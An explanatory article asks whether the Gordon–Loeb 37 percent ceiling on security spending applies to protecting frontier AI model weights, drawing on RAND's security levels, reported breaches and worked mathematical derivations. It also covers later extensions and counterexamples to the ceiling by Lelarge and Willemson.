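# Does the Gordon–Loeb Limit on Security Spending Apply to Frontier AI Model Weights?

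## What model weights are and why their protection is a budgeting question

The Gordon–Loeb model is an economic account of how much an organisation should spend on protecting information. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting scholars at the University of Maryland, published it in 2002. Its best-known result is that the best amount to spend rarely exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the organisation can expect from a breach. Gordon and Loeb had ordinary business information in mind, such as customer lists and accounts ledgers. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hold a different kind of information, the weights of their models, and it is not obvious that the result applies to them.

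Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. The developer chooses an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) in the terabytes. RAND focused on the weights because producing them takes all the expensive ingredients of a model: data, algorithmic improvements and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who copies the file pays only for the break-in, instead of having to assemble all those ingredients again.

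Stolen customer records cause harm mostly through the people listed in them. Fraud follows, then lawsuits and notification letters, and some customers leave. But the company can limit the damage afterwards by resetting passwords and canceling cards, and much of the stolen data becomes outdated.

A thief who copies a model's weights and has suitable hardware can run the model as well as the developer can from the first day. The developer still has the original and continues to sell access to it, so it may see no sign of the theft. It also cannot get the copy back. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, anyone who downloads a model with public weights can remove its safety guardrails, share copies freely and run it on private systems outside anyone's control. Much the same would be true of a stolen model once the thief shared it.

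Safety training is also cheap to remove. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, stripped it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, argues that a developer that loses its weights is harmed more by losing its safeguards and any say over who uses the model, and for what, than by losing very expensive intellectual property.

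A thief still needs computing power. According to RAND, someone holding stolen weights would need the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough hardware for inference (running the finished model). In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), which is trivial for one user but substantial for a business with millions of users. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argued that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allowed for an exception if the stolen model was not yet on the market and performed unusually well for its price.

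The developer's loss depends a good deal on who steals the model. A government with a modest stock of chips could use it for its own hacking or research with little effect on the developer's sales, but a rival company with large data centres could reduce those sales much more.

### Attacker tiers and security levels

RAND's report also supplies the terms most people now use to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND sorted attackers by resources and skill into five tiers, which it calls "operational capacity categories". Each tier has all the abilities of the tiers below it. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to withstand the attacker tier with the same number.

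| Security level | Attacker tier | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
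| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | Dedicated teams that tailor their tools and research to a single organisation |

RAND's security levels are less precise than they look. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart attackers in its tier. The SL5 definition is weaker and requires only that someone could plausibly claim this of the system. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a formal standard. They are also categories, and the Gordon–Loeb model needs a probability, so anyone applying it would still have to estimate the chance of theft at a level such as SL3.

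The leading developers do not publish their own security levels, so the available estimates are guesses by people close to the industry. In February 2024, Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, while a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on SL4 and some were still much lower.

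*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from spring 2026, gives the most recent estimate, placing frontier AI companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic meets one measure from the SL4 list by allowing only approved programs to run, and partly meets another by limiting how fast data can leave its network. The limit would slow the theft of terabytes of weights, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

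The three estimates suggest slow progress from SL2 towards SL3 and a little beyond, but they come from three different people, none of whom published a measurement. The upper limit is less uncertain, since current best practices at frontier AI organisations do not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, went further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined effort by a highly capable state. If these assessments are roughly right, a leading developer today can probably keep out most criminals, but probably not a major intelligence agency that has made it a top priority.

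### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's closed weights (weights the developer keeps to itself), though there have been several near misses.

The oldest cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one and perhaps two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day. It based this count on press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

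The nearest recent case involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, Fireworks disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to access customer accounts. A month later it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Chinese-language news report, specified that the last item meant incomplete model weights. The culprits were a well-known criminal group with financial motives, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. This does look like a case of criminals reaching weights, but the weights were unfinished and belonged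 to a hosting company's customers, and were not those of a frontier developer's flagship model.

Anthropic had a different kind of lapse in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a group of unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. They could run the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

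People sometimes confuse weight theft with distillation, which Just Security describes as training a "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's answers, so its developer does not need to obtain the teacher's weights. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Better security for the weights would not stop distillation, so any losses it causes the American developers should not be counted among those that such security could prevent.

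A developer should probably take little comfort from the lack of a confirmed theft. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Fireworks case is a milder example of the problem. According to 林, the company's first disclosure reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and the correction took about a month. The absence of public cases is consistent with either a low chance of theft or a high chance of theft that stays secret. A developer therefore cannot estimate its own risk from the public record, whereas a retailer can at least begin to do so from decades of stolen card numbers.

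### Expected loss and the 37 percent ceiling

A developer that spends more on security has less to spend on everything else, especially computing power. Spending nothing on protecting the weights invites theft, but spending without limit would leave no money to train the next model. The best amount lies somewhere in between, and the natural starting point for finding it is the expected loss from theft.

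The expected loss is the vulnerability, *v*, multiplied by the potential loss, *L*. The vulnerability is the chance that an attempted breach succeeds if the company spends no more on security. The potential loss is the loss from a breach multiplied by the threat probability, *t*, which is the chance that someone attempts a breach during the period in question.

Take an invented firm, which the later sections will call the example developer. All its figures are illustrative and describe no real company. An attempt on its weights is certain (*t* = 1), an attempt has a 30 percent chance of success (*v* = 0.3), and a theft would cost the firm $10 billion. Since *t* is 1, *L* is also $10 billion, and the expected loss is

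0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion.

Thirty-seven percent of that is about $1.1 billion. If the Gordon–Loeb result applies, the example developer should spend no more than this on additional security for its weights over the period, and the best amount may well be lower.

A firm facing an expected loss of $3 billion should spend far less than $3 billion on security, because each additional dollar tends to reduce the risk by less. Suppose that each $200 million halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. The first $200 million then cuts the expected loss by $1.5 billion and the second by $750 million, and eventually another $200 million costs more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss.

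This matters in practice to a developer because the estimates of what to spend vary so widely. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division. This is close to the Gordon–Loeb limit of 37 percent only by coincidence, since that limit is a share of the expected loss, not of the budget. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities, which the US government would own and build jointly with industry, would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the Gordon–Loeb limit held, it would cap the example developer's spending at $1.1 billion and greatly narrow the range.

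In September 2026, Gordon and Loeb, with Lei Zhou, published "Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective", which applies the Gordon–Loeb model to a world where AI has made cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging. They again recommended that organisations generally keep security spending at or below 37 percent of the expected loss, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). The model is static, but they think executives can keep updating the chance of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as conditions change.

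Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also listed eight difficulties in setting a security budget. Several are especially serious for model weights, including extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach, the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses, and losses that fall on customers, partners and national security. The university's announcement presents the 37 percent figure as a benchmark for public and private organisations and does not mention model weights. Applying it to weights assumes that attackers will not adapt to the defence and that someone can put a finite figure on the loss. Both assumptions are easier to justify for a customer database than for a model that a foreign intelligence service may want.

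## The Gordon–Loeb model and where the 37 percent comes from

The model goes back to the spring of 1999, when Gordon and Loeb were discussing how security competes with a firm's other investments for money. They spent that summer looking for a rigorous economic model of how much a firm should spend on security and were surprised to find none, as Gordon told Daly (2016) in *Learn the Fundamentals of the Gordon Loeb Cyber Investment Model*. They built their own and published it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), in ACM Transactions on Information and System Security. ActiveCyber (2026), a website about cyber defence, reports that the paper has more than 2,100 citations on Google Scholar, with more in 2025 than in any earlier year. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the model to spending on controls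 over AI agents.

Despite its citations, the model had not been tested against real firms by 2016, when Gordon told Daly that the only validation so far was a simple simulation. Testing it inside a real organisation is difficult because it uses expected values, so a fair test would need many repeated trials. The 37 percent is best understood as a mathematical result that follows from a few assumptions, and whether it applies to model weights depends on whether those assumptions hold for them.

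### Three numbers and a curve

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm that already has some security and is thinking of buying more to protect one "information set", here a file of model weights. They describe the information set with three numbers: the threat probability *t*, the vulnerability *v*, and λ (lambda), the money the firm loses in a breach.

The firm can do something about *v* but, by assumption, nothing about *t*. Gordon and Loeb therefore hold *t* fixed and fold it into the loss, which gives the potential loss, *L* = *t*λ. (Readers who go on to the later literature should watch the symbols. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, *v* already includes the chance of an attempt.)

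Vulnerability runs from 0 to 1. Gordon and Loeb's example of 0 is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which nobody can use. Their example of 1 is a listed company's earnings for the last quarter, which are already public. Weights lie somewhere in between, since a developer has to keep them on working machines to sell access to the model.

The firm chooses only *z*, the number of dollars it spends on additional security. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) stress in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that a firm with *z* = 0 still has its existing protection and simply adds nothing to it. The example developer's 30 percent is the chance of a successful theft with all its present guards, passwords and network controls in place.

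The breach-probability function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attempted breach succeeds once the firm has spent *z* dollars protecting information that started with vulnerability *v*. Gordon and Loeb do not specify a general form for this function, but they require it to meet three conditions.

**A1.** S(z, 0) = 0 for every *z*. Information that nobody could steal to begin with stays that way, whatever the firm spends.

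**A2.** S(0, v) = v. If the firm spends nothing more, the chance of a breach stays where it was.

**A3.** For *v* between 0 and 1, S_z < 0 and S_zz > 0, and S(z, v) approaches 0 as *z* grows without limit. S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, and S_zz is the rate at which S_z changes. Each extra dollar therefore lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, but no finite amount eliminates it.

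A3 also implies that spending even a tiny sum improves security. Gordon and Loeb defend this by pointing to the security the firm already has. If its IT staff already spend part of their time on security, the firm can ask them for a few more hours and expect a small improvement.

### Where the firm should stop

Spending *z* lowers the expected loss from *vL* to S(z, v)·L. The net benefit is that saving minus its cost:

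net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm wants to make this as large as possible. It should keep spending as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar, and stop when another dollar saves exactly one. In symbols, the stopping point satisfies

−S_z(z, v)·L = 1.

Economists call this a first-order condition. The left side is the fall in breach probability from one more dollar of spending, multiplied by the potential loss, which gives the expected saving from that dollar. It has a minus sign because S_z is negative. The right side is the dollar itself.

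*Investing in Cybersecurity* applies the rule to a fictional maker of household appliances that spends in steps of $1 million. A breach of one of its databases would cost $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening, for an expected loss of $20 million. The guide assumes that spending *z* million dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + *z*. The first million therefore halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. The company stops there because a fifth would save only about $670,000.

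Two results follow from the rule without a specific formula for S. First, the best amount to spend is always less than the expected loss, *vL*, because security cannot save more than that, and a firm that spent all of *vL* would get back less than it paid. Second, the best amount is zero if even the first dollar spent saves a dollar or less.

With *v* held fixed, a larger potential loss *L* makes each dollar of security save more, so Gordon and Loeb find that the best level of spending rises with *L*. Whether it also rises with *v* depends on the shape of the curve.

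### The two families of curves

"Less than the expected loss" is a weak limit. To get to 37 percent, Gordon and Loeb had to choose formulas for S. They chose two families, largely because the algebra is easy, and called them class I and class II, though "power-law" and "exponential" describe them better.

The power-law curves have the form

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β,

where α (alpha) is greater than 0 and β (beta) is at least 1. Both numbers measure how productive security spending is, so a higher value of either means a lower risk for the same money. The appliance maker's database follows a curve of this kind, with β = 1. The best spending is

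z = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α,

or zero if *v* is no greater than 1/(αβL). Beyond that threshold, more vulnerable information always deserves more money.

The paper's own example takes β = 1, α = 0.00001, *L* = $400,000 and *v* = 1. The formula gives a best spending of $100,000, which is 25 percent of the expected loss. That money halves the chance of a breach and so saves $200,000. For *v* = 0.5 the best spending falls to $41,421, or 20.7 percent of an expected loss that is now $200,000. (The paper prints this vulnerability as 0.52, but its figures fit 0.5.)

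When β = 1, no choice of the other numbers takes the best share above 25 percent. For a general β the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). This comes to about 30 percent for β = 2 and 35 percent for β = 10, and it creeps up towards 1/e, or 36.8 percent, as β grows. (The number *e*, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms, written ln.)

The exponential curves have the form

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1),

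with α greater than 0, and their best spending, where it is above zero, is

z = ln(−αvL ln v)/(−α ln v).

Here spending raises the vulnerability to a higher power, which reduces a middling probability much more than a high one. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, which halves the risk, but squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, which cuts it by only a tenth. Very vulnerable information is therefore very expensive to protect, and above some level of vulnerability it is not worth protecting at all.

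Gordon and Loeb show this with the same α and *L* as before. The firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 0.1, where there is little risk to remove, or above about 0.7, where spending barely reduces it. Information with *v* = 0.9 carries an expected loss of $360,000, yet the first dollar of security would save only 38 cents. With *v* = 0.5, the first dollar saves $1.39, and the best spending is about $47,000. Their real-world example is the news that a company wants to sell a division. So many employees and business contacts may know about it that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

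This result does not hold for every curve, so it is not general advice to abandon the most exposed information. Under a power-law curve with β = 1 and the same α and *L*, the optimal spending on the information with *v* = 0.9 is almost $90,000, while under the exponential curve it is zero. Both curves satisfy A1 to A3, so a firm that does not know its curve cannot tell whether to protect that information.

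Both families have the same limit. Proposition 3 of the paper states that the best spending for any curve in either family is below (1/e)vL, or about 36.8 percent of the expected loss. Strictly, it should read "at or below", since the best spending for an exponential curve can be exactly 1/e of the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb give some reasons to think that the result is more than an artifact of two convenient formulas. The two families of formulas have little in common apart from A1 to A3, and the limit holds however productive the spending is. It also holds if part of the risk comes from sources that security spending cannot reduce. But they acknowledge that the result depends on new security having no fixed cost. If the firm has to pay a lump sum *F* before the spending does any good, the best total as a share of the expected loss rises by F/vL, and a large enough *F* makes it better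 to buy nothing.

### Deriving the limit in the simplest case

The exponential family gives the shortest route to the 37 percent. Hold *v* fixed and write *k* for −α ln v, which is a positive number. The curve becomes

S = v·e^(−kz).

On this curve every extra dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. The example developer's security works this way, with each $200 million halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. The net benefit of spending *z* is

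vL(1 − e^(−kz)) − z.

The saving from one more dollar is kvL·e^(−kz). Setting it equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives the best spending:

z = ln(kvL)/k.

Dividing by the expected loss, *vL*, turns this into a share. If *x* stands for kvL, then

best share = ln(x)/x.

So the best share depends on a single number. And *x* has a plain meaning: it is the number of dollars that the first dollar of security saves. (Put *z* = 0 into the expression for the saving from one more dollar, and kvL is what remains.)

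If *x* is 1 or less, the first dollar does not pay for itself and the firm should spend nothing. As *x* rises above 1, the best share climbs, reaching 34.7 percent at *x* = 2. It eventually falls because, when security is very effective, a modest sum removes nearly all the risk and further spending gains little. The best share is 23 percent at *x* = 10 and below 5 percent at *x* = 100.

The share, ln(x)/x, peaks where its slope, (1 − ln x)/x², is zero. This happens when ln x = 1, or x = e. The maximum share is therefore ln(e)/e = 1/e, or about 36.8 percent.

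The 37 percent is the optimal share only for a firm whose first dollar of security reduces its expected loss by about $2.72. That firm spends 36.8 percent of its original expected loss on security, still expects to lose another 36.8 percent, and is better off by the remaining 26.4 percent. A firm whose first dollar saves either more or less than that should spend a smaller share.

### The example developer

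The example developer, whose figures are all invented, has an expected loss of $3 billion and a ceiling of $1.10 billion. Since each $200 million of spending halves the risk, *k* is ln(2) divided by $200 million, or about 0.00347 per million dollars. Multiplying by the expected loss of $3,000 million gives *x* ≈ 10.4, so the first dollar spent on security reduces the expected loss by more than ten dollars. The best amount to spend is ln(10.4)/10.4 of the expected loss, which is about 22.5 percent, or $676 million. That spending halves the risk about 3.4 times, cutting the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30 percent to about 2.9 percent.

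We can also get the same answer by adding the spending to the loss that remains and finding the smallest total. Lelarge sets up the firm's problem this way in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), which makes the numbers easy to compare.

| Additional spending | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
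| $200 million | 15% | $1,500 million | $1,700 million |
| $400 million | 7.5% | $750 million | $1,150 million |
| $600 million | 3.75% | $375 million | $975 million |
| $676 million (best) | 2.9% | $289 million | $964 million |
| $800 million | 1.9% | $188 million | $988 million |
| $1,104 million (ceiling) | 0.65% | $65 million | $1,169 million |

The total changes very little between $600 million and $800 million. A developer that spent $100 million more or less than the best amount would lose only a few tens of millions of dollars, which is somewhat reassuring because the inputs are so rough.

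The best amount of spending also leaves a 2.9 percent chance of losing the weights, which may sound high for something this valuable. Under these assumptions, though, the developer would have to spend more than a dollar to remove another dollar of expected loss.

The example developer would reach the ceiling only if its security spending were much less effective. If each halving cost about $765 million instead of $200 million, *x* would equal *e* and the developer should spend the full $1.10 billion. If each halving cost $2.1 billion or more, the developer should spend nothing extra, even with an expected loss of $3 billion.

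### What people get wrong about the 37 percent

The most common mistake is to treat the limit as a recommended budget. If the example developer spent the full $1.10 billion the limit allows, it would spend $428 million more than the best amount and save only another $223 million, wasting about $205 million. Gordon and Loeb wrote that the best share is substantially below 37 percent in most cases. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), a FAIR Institute guide for security managers, correctly calls the limit "a constraint rather than a target".

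Another mistake people make is to apply the 37 percent to what the information is worth or what a breach would cost, rather than to the expected loss. For the example developer, 37 percent of the $10 billion potential loss would be $3.7 billion, which exceeds the whole expected loss and is more than three times the actual ceiling.

Stogner and Voicu define the limit correctly but then paraphrase it as about "a third of what you stand to lose", which most readers would take to mean the full damage. Elsewhere they describe it as 37 cents for each dollar of risk mitigated, which applies the percentage to the part of the expected loss that the spending removes. In their example, a bank expects to lose $850,000 a year to ransomware and could cut this by $567,000 with an email filter. They correctly put the limit at about $315,000 a year, which is 37 percent of the $850,000. Applying 37 percent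 to the $567,000 reduction, as their "risk mitigated" wording implies, would give about $210,000.

The same example shows that a firm can spend more than the limit and still come out ahead. The filter costs $1 million over three years, slightly above a three-year limit of $943,500, but its net present value (benefits minus costs, with later years counting for less) is about $366,000. The limit applies to the best amount to spend, and spending more than that can still be better than spending nothing. The example developer could spend $2.9 billion and still gain about $100 million compared with doing nothing, but it would give up most of the possible gain.

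The limit applies only to spending beyond the firm's existing security, and it is measured against the expected loss with that security in place. A developer with an expensive security team can reasonably have a total security budget above 37 percent of its current expected loss, because the team already helps keep that loss down.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent limit for two families of curves, and their proof doesn't cover any others. Stogner and Voicu make a subtler mistake by attributing the number to tests of the model across a wide range of assumptions and concluding that it holds "no matter the assumptions".

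### The assumptions

The 2002 model rests on the following assumptions, some of them explicit in the paper and others implied by what it leaves out.

- The firm makes one decision for one period, so delays, later adjustments and the time value of money play no part.
- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary.
- Each information set faces a single threat.
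- The threat is exogenous: the chance of an attempt stays the same whatever the firm spends, and attackers do not change their methods in response.
- The loss is a fixed sum that the firm can estimate, and it is finite and smaller than some very large amount, which excludes catastrophes and the protection of national assets.
- Only the firm's own loss counts, not the harm that a breach does to others.
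- The firm knows its vulnerability and knows how spending will change it.
- The firm can spend any amount, however small, without first paying a fixed cost.
- The breach probability falls smoothly as spending rises, with each dollar achieving less than the one before.
- Enough spending can bring the breach probability as close to zero as the firm wants.
- Each information set stands alone, so that money spent on one does not protect another with related risks.
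- The firm's managers and its head of security want the same thing.

A1 to A3 restrict only the shape of the curve, so many curves outside the two families also satisfy them. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit holds for all such curves. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) recounts how Willemson later showed that it does not, by constructing curves that meet the original conditions but for which the best level of spending approaches half the expected loss.

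## When the bound holds and when it fails mathematically

Willemson's curves satisfy A1 to A3 but break the 37 percent limit, so those conditions do not guarantee it. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge proved that the limit holds for every breach-probability function that is non-increasing and log-convex in spending.

A function is log-convex if its logarithm is convex. Here, that means each extra dollar cuts the breach probability by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or by a smaller one. A3 is weaker and requires only that each dollar remove fewer percentage *points* than the one before. Suppose three equal purchases reduce the chance of theft from 30 percent to 18, then to 9, then to 3. The drops are 12, 9 and 6 points, so returns diminish as A3 requires. But the purchases remove 40, 50 and 67 percent of the remaining risk, so the curve is not log-convex.

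Both of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves are log-convex. The exponential curves are the borderline case, in which every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining breach probability, while on the power-law curves that percentage falls as spending grows. Lelarge's theorem therefore includes Gordon and Loeb's Proposition 3 as a special case. It also covers power-law curves with β between 0 and 1, which they left out.

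### Lelarge's proof

For the proof, let *B* be the best amount to spend and *R* = S(B, v)·L the expected loss that remains after spending it. At *B*, spending one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the remaining expected loss has a slope of −1. The slope of a function's logarithm is the function's slope divided by its value, so the logarithm of the remaining expected loss has a slope of −1/R at *B*.

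A convex curve never falls below any of its tangent lines. Take the tangent to the logarithm at *B* and follow it back to zero spending, where the expected loss is *vL*. The line rises by B/R along the way, so

ln(vL) ≥ ln R + B/R.

Taking exponentials and rearranging gives

B/(vL) ≤ (B/R)·e^(−B/R).

The left side is the best spending as a share of the expected loss. The right side has the form r·e^(−r), which is never more than 1/e and reaches that value only at r = 1. The best share is therefore at most 36.8 percent.

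The ratio B/R is the firm's spending divided by the loss it still expects after that spending. For the example developer it is $676 million over $289 million, or about 2.34, which makes the right side 22.5 percent. This exactly equals the developer's best share because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line and so coincides with its tangent.

Lelarge also covers curves with corners, where the slope at *B* may not exist. If the logarithm were below the line at any point, convexity would put it below the line right next to *B* too. The firm could then lower its total cost by moving there, so *B* would not be the best amount.

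The proof does not use A3's assumption that enough spending can bring the risk close to zero, so the limit also holds for log-convex curves that level off above zero.

In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou credit Lelarge and Baryshnikov (2012, *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*) with extending the original result to many curves. They also acknowledge that the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) report in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* that Baryshnikov showed log-convexity is a necessary condition for the result.

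The limit can still hold for an individual curve that is not log-convex. If only one purchase does any good, and it cuts the chance of theft from 30 percent to 21 percent, the curve has a sudden step and is not log-convex. But the purchase saves only 30 percent of the expected loss, so no sensible developer would pay more than that for it, and spending stays below the 37 percent limit. Without log-convexity, the limit is not guaranteed, and whether a particular developer should exceed it depends on the details.

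### Why security might be log-convex

Lelarge gives a reason to expect log-convexity in ordinary security. If a thief has to get past several protections that fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each. For example, if two protections each stop half of all attempts, a quarter get through.

A sensible developer first buys whatever removes the largest percentage of the remaining risk per dollar, so that percentage falls as spending rises. Suppose three protections each halve the remaining risk and cost $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. The first removes 50 percent of the remaining risk for $100 million, the second about 29 percent for each $100 million spent, and the third about 16 percent.

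If a developer has a fixed budget and must buy each protection whole or not at all, it faces a knapsack problem, and the resulting curve has steps. Lelarge gets a log-convex curve by assuming that the developer can buy any fraction of a protection and receive a matching fraction of its effect on a logarithmic scale, but also remarks that discrete investments are often more natural in practice.

How much this matters depends on the size of the pieces. Take *n* identical protections, each of which leaves a fraction *s* of the risk it meets. The last of them saves (1 − s)s^(n−1) of the original expected loss, and the developer should not pay more for it than that. As all *n* cost the same, the most that the whole set can justify is

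n(1 − s)s^(n−1)

of the expected loss. If each protection halves the risk, this can reach 50 percent. Two protections that each cost just under a quarter of the expected loss are both worth buying, since the first saves half of it and the second a quarter. If each protection removes only a tenth of the risk, the maximum is about 39 percent. A security programme made up of many small, independent measures should therefore come close to obeying the limit, even though nobody can buy half a firewall.

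Gordon and Loeb defended their smooth curves on similar grounds. They conceded that a firm often has to buy new security technology in one piece to get any benefit, but argued that it can usually spread the spending over small increments and reverse some of it later by laying off security staff or selling equipment. This fairly describes much corporate security, including many of the protections for model weights. Monitoring staff, access reviews and tests by hired hackers can all grow a little at a time.

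### Protections that share a point of failure

The assumption that safeguards fail independently is harder to defend. Weights are protected by access controls, encryption and monitoring, but an attacker who has stolen the right administrator's credentials might be able to get through the access controls, decrypt the file and switch off the monitoring. Multiplying the three failure rates would then greatly understate the chance of theft.

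The limit still holds when there is a shared weakness that nobody can fix, although the developer's spending is less effective. The weakness sets a minimum chance of theft. As spending pushes the risk down towards this minimum, each dollar removes a smaller percentage of the total, so the curve stays log-convex.

The limit may fail when the developer *can* fix the shared weakness, but only with one large purchase. In a modified version of the example, again with invented figures, 20 points of the developer's 30 percent chance of theft come from ordinary intrusions and 10 from stolen administrator credentials. The developer can reduce each risk with a separate $700 million purchase, which works only if bought whole. A package of ordinary measures cuts the risk from intrusions to 2 points, and an overhaul of administrator access cuts the risk from stolen credentials to 1 point.

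The ordinary package first reduces the total risk from 30 percent to 12, removing 60 percent of it. For the same price, the overhaul then reduces the risk from 12 percent to 3, removing 75 percent of what is left. Log-convexity fails because the second purchase removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the first. Both purchases are worth making, since the first reduces the expected loss by $1.8 billion and the second by $900 million. The developer should therefore spend $1.4 billion, or 47 percent of its original expected loss.

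The bound fails here more because the measures can't be bought in small amounts than because of the shared weakness. If the developer could buy both in small amounts, and every dollar removed the same percentage of its part of the risk, the best total spend would be about $935 million, or 31 percent. More generally, if each route to the weights has its own log-convex curve and the developer divides its money optimally among them, the combined curve is also log-convex.

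### Willemson's counterexamples

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built the counterexamples from the family

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below *b*, and zero from there on. Here *b* is the price of complete security and *k* controls the shape of the curve. Complete security is possible against some threats, Willemson argues. The paper's example, presumably not meant as advice, is a threat from one particular person, which the firm could end by hiring a hit man.

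On these curves the percentage cut per dollar rises all the way to *b*, so they are the reverse of log-convex. The first-order condition gives the best spending. Dividing it by the expected loss and choosing the least favourable price *b* gives a highest best share of

((k − 1)/k)^(k−1).

At that point the firm spends b/k. Suppose the example developer, with its usual $3 billion expected loss, could make its weights completely safe for $4 billion, and k = 3. It then does best to spend $1.33 billion, or 44 percent of the expected loss, which leaves an expected loss of about $890 million.

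| Shape *k* | Highest best share of expected loss | Expected loss remaining | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 3 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| 1.1 | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| 1.01 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Willemson's main result is for *k* above 2, where the share can come arbitrarily close to 50 percent. The curves reach zero at *b*, which A3 forbids, so Willemson replaces the last stretch with a smooth tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The tail begins beyond the optimal spending level, so that level doesn't change.

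For *k* between 1 and 2, the share can approach 100 percent. Willemson presents this as the result of dropping the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, be continuous. When *k* is below 2, the second derivative grows without limit as spending nears *b*. But the same repair works here, because it cuts off the part of the curve where this happens. The best share can therefore come as close to 100 percent as one likes even for curves that fully satisfy A1 to A3.

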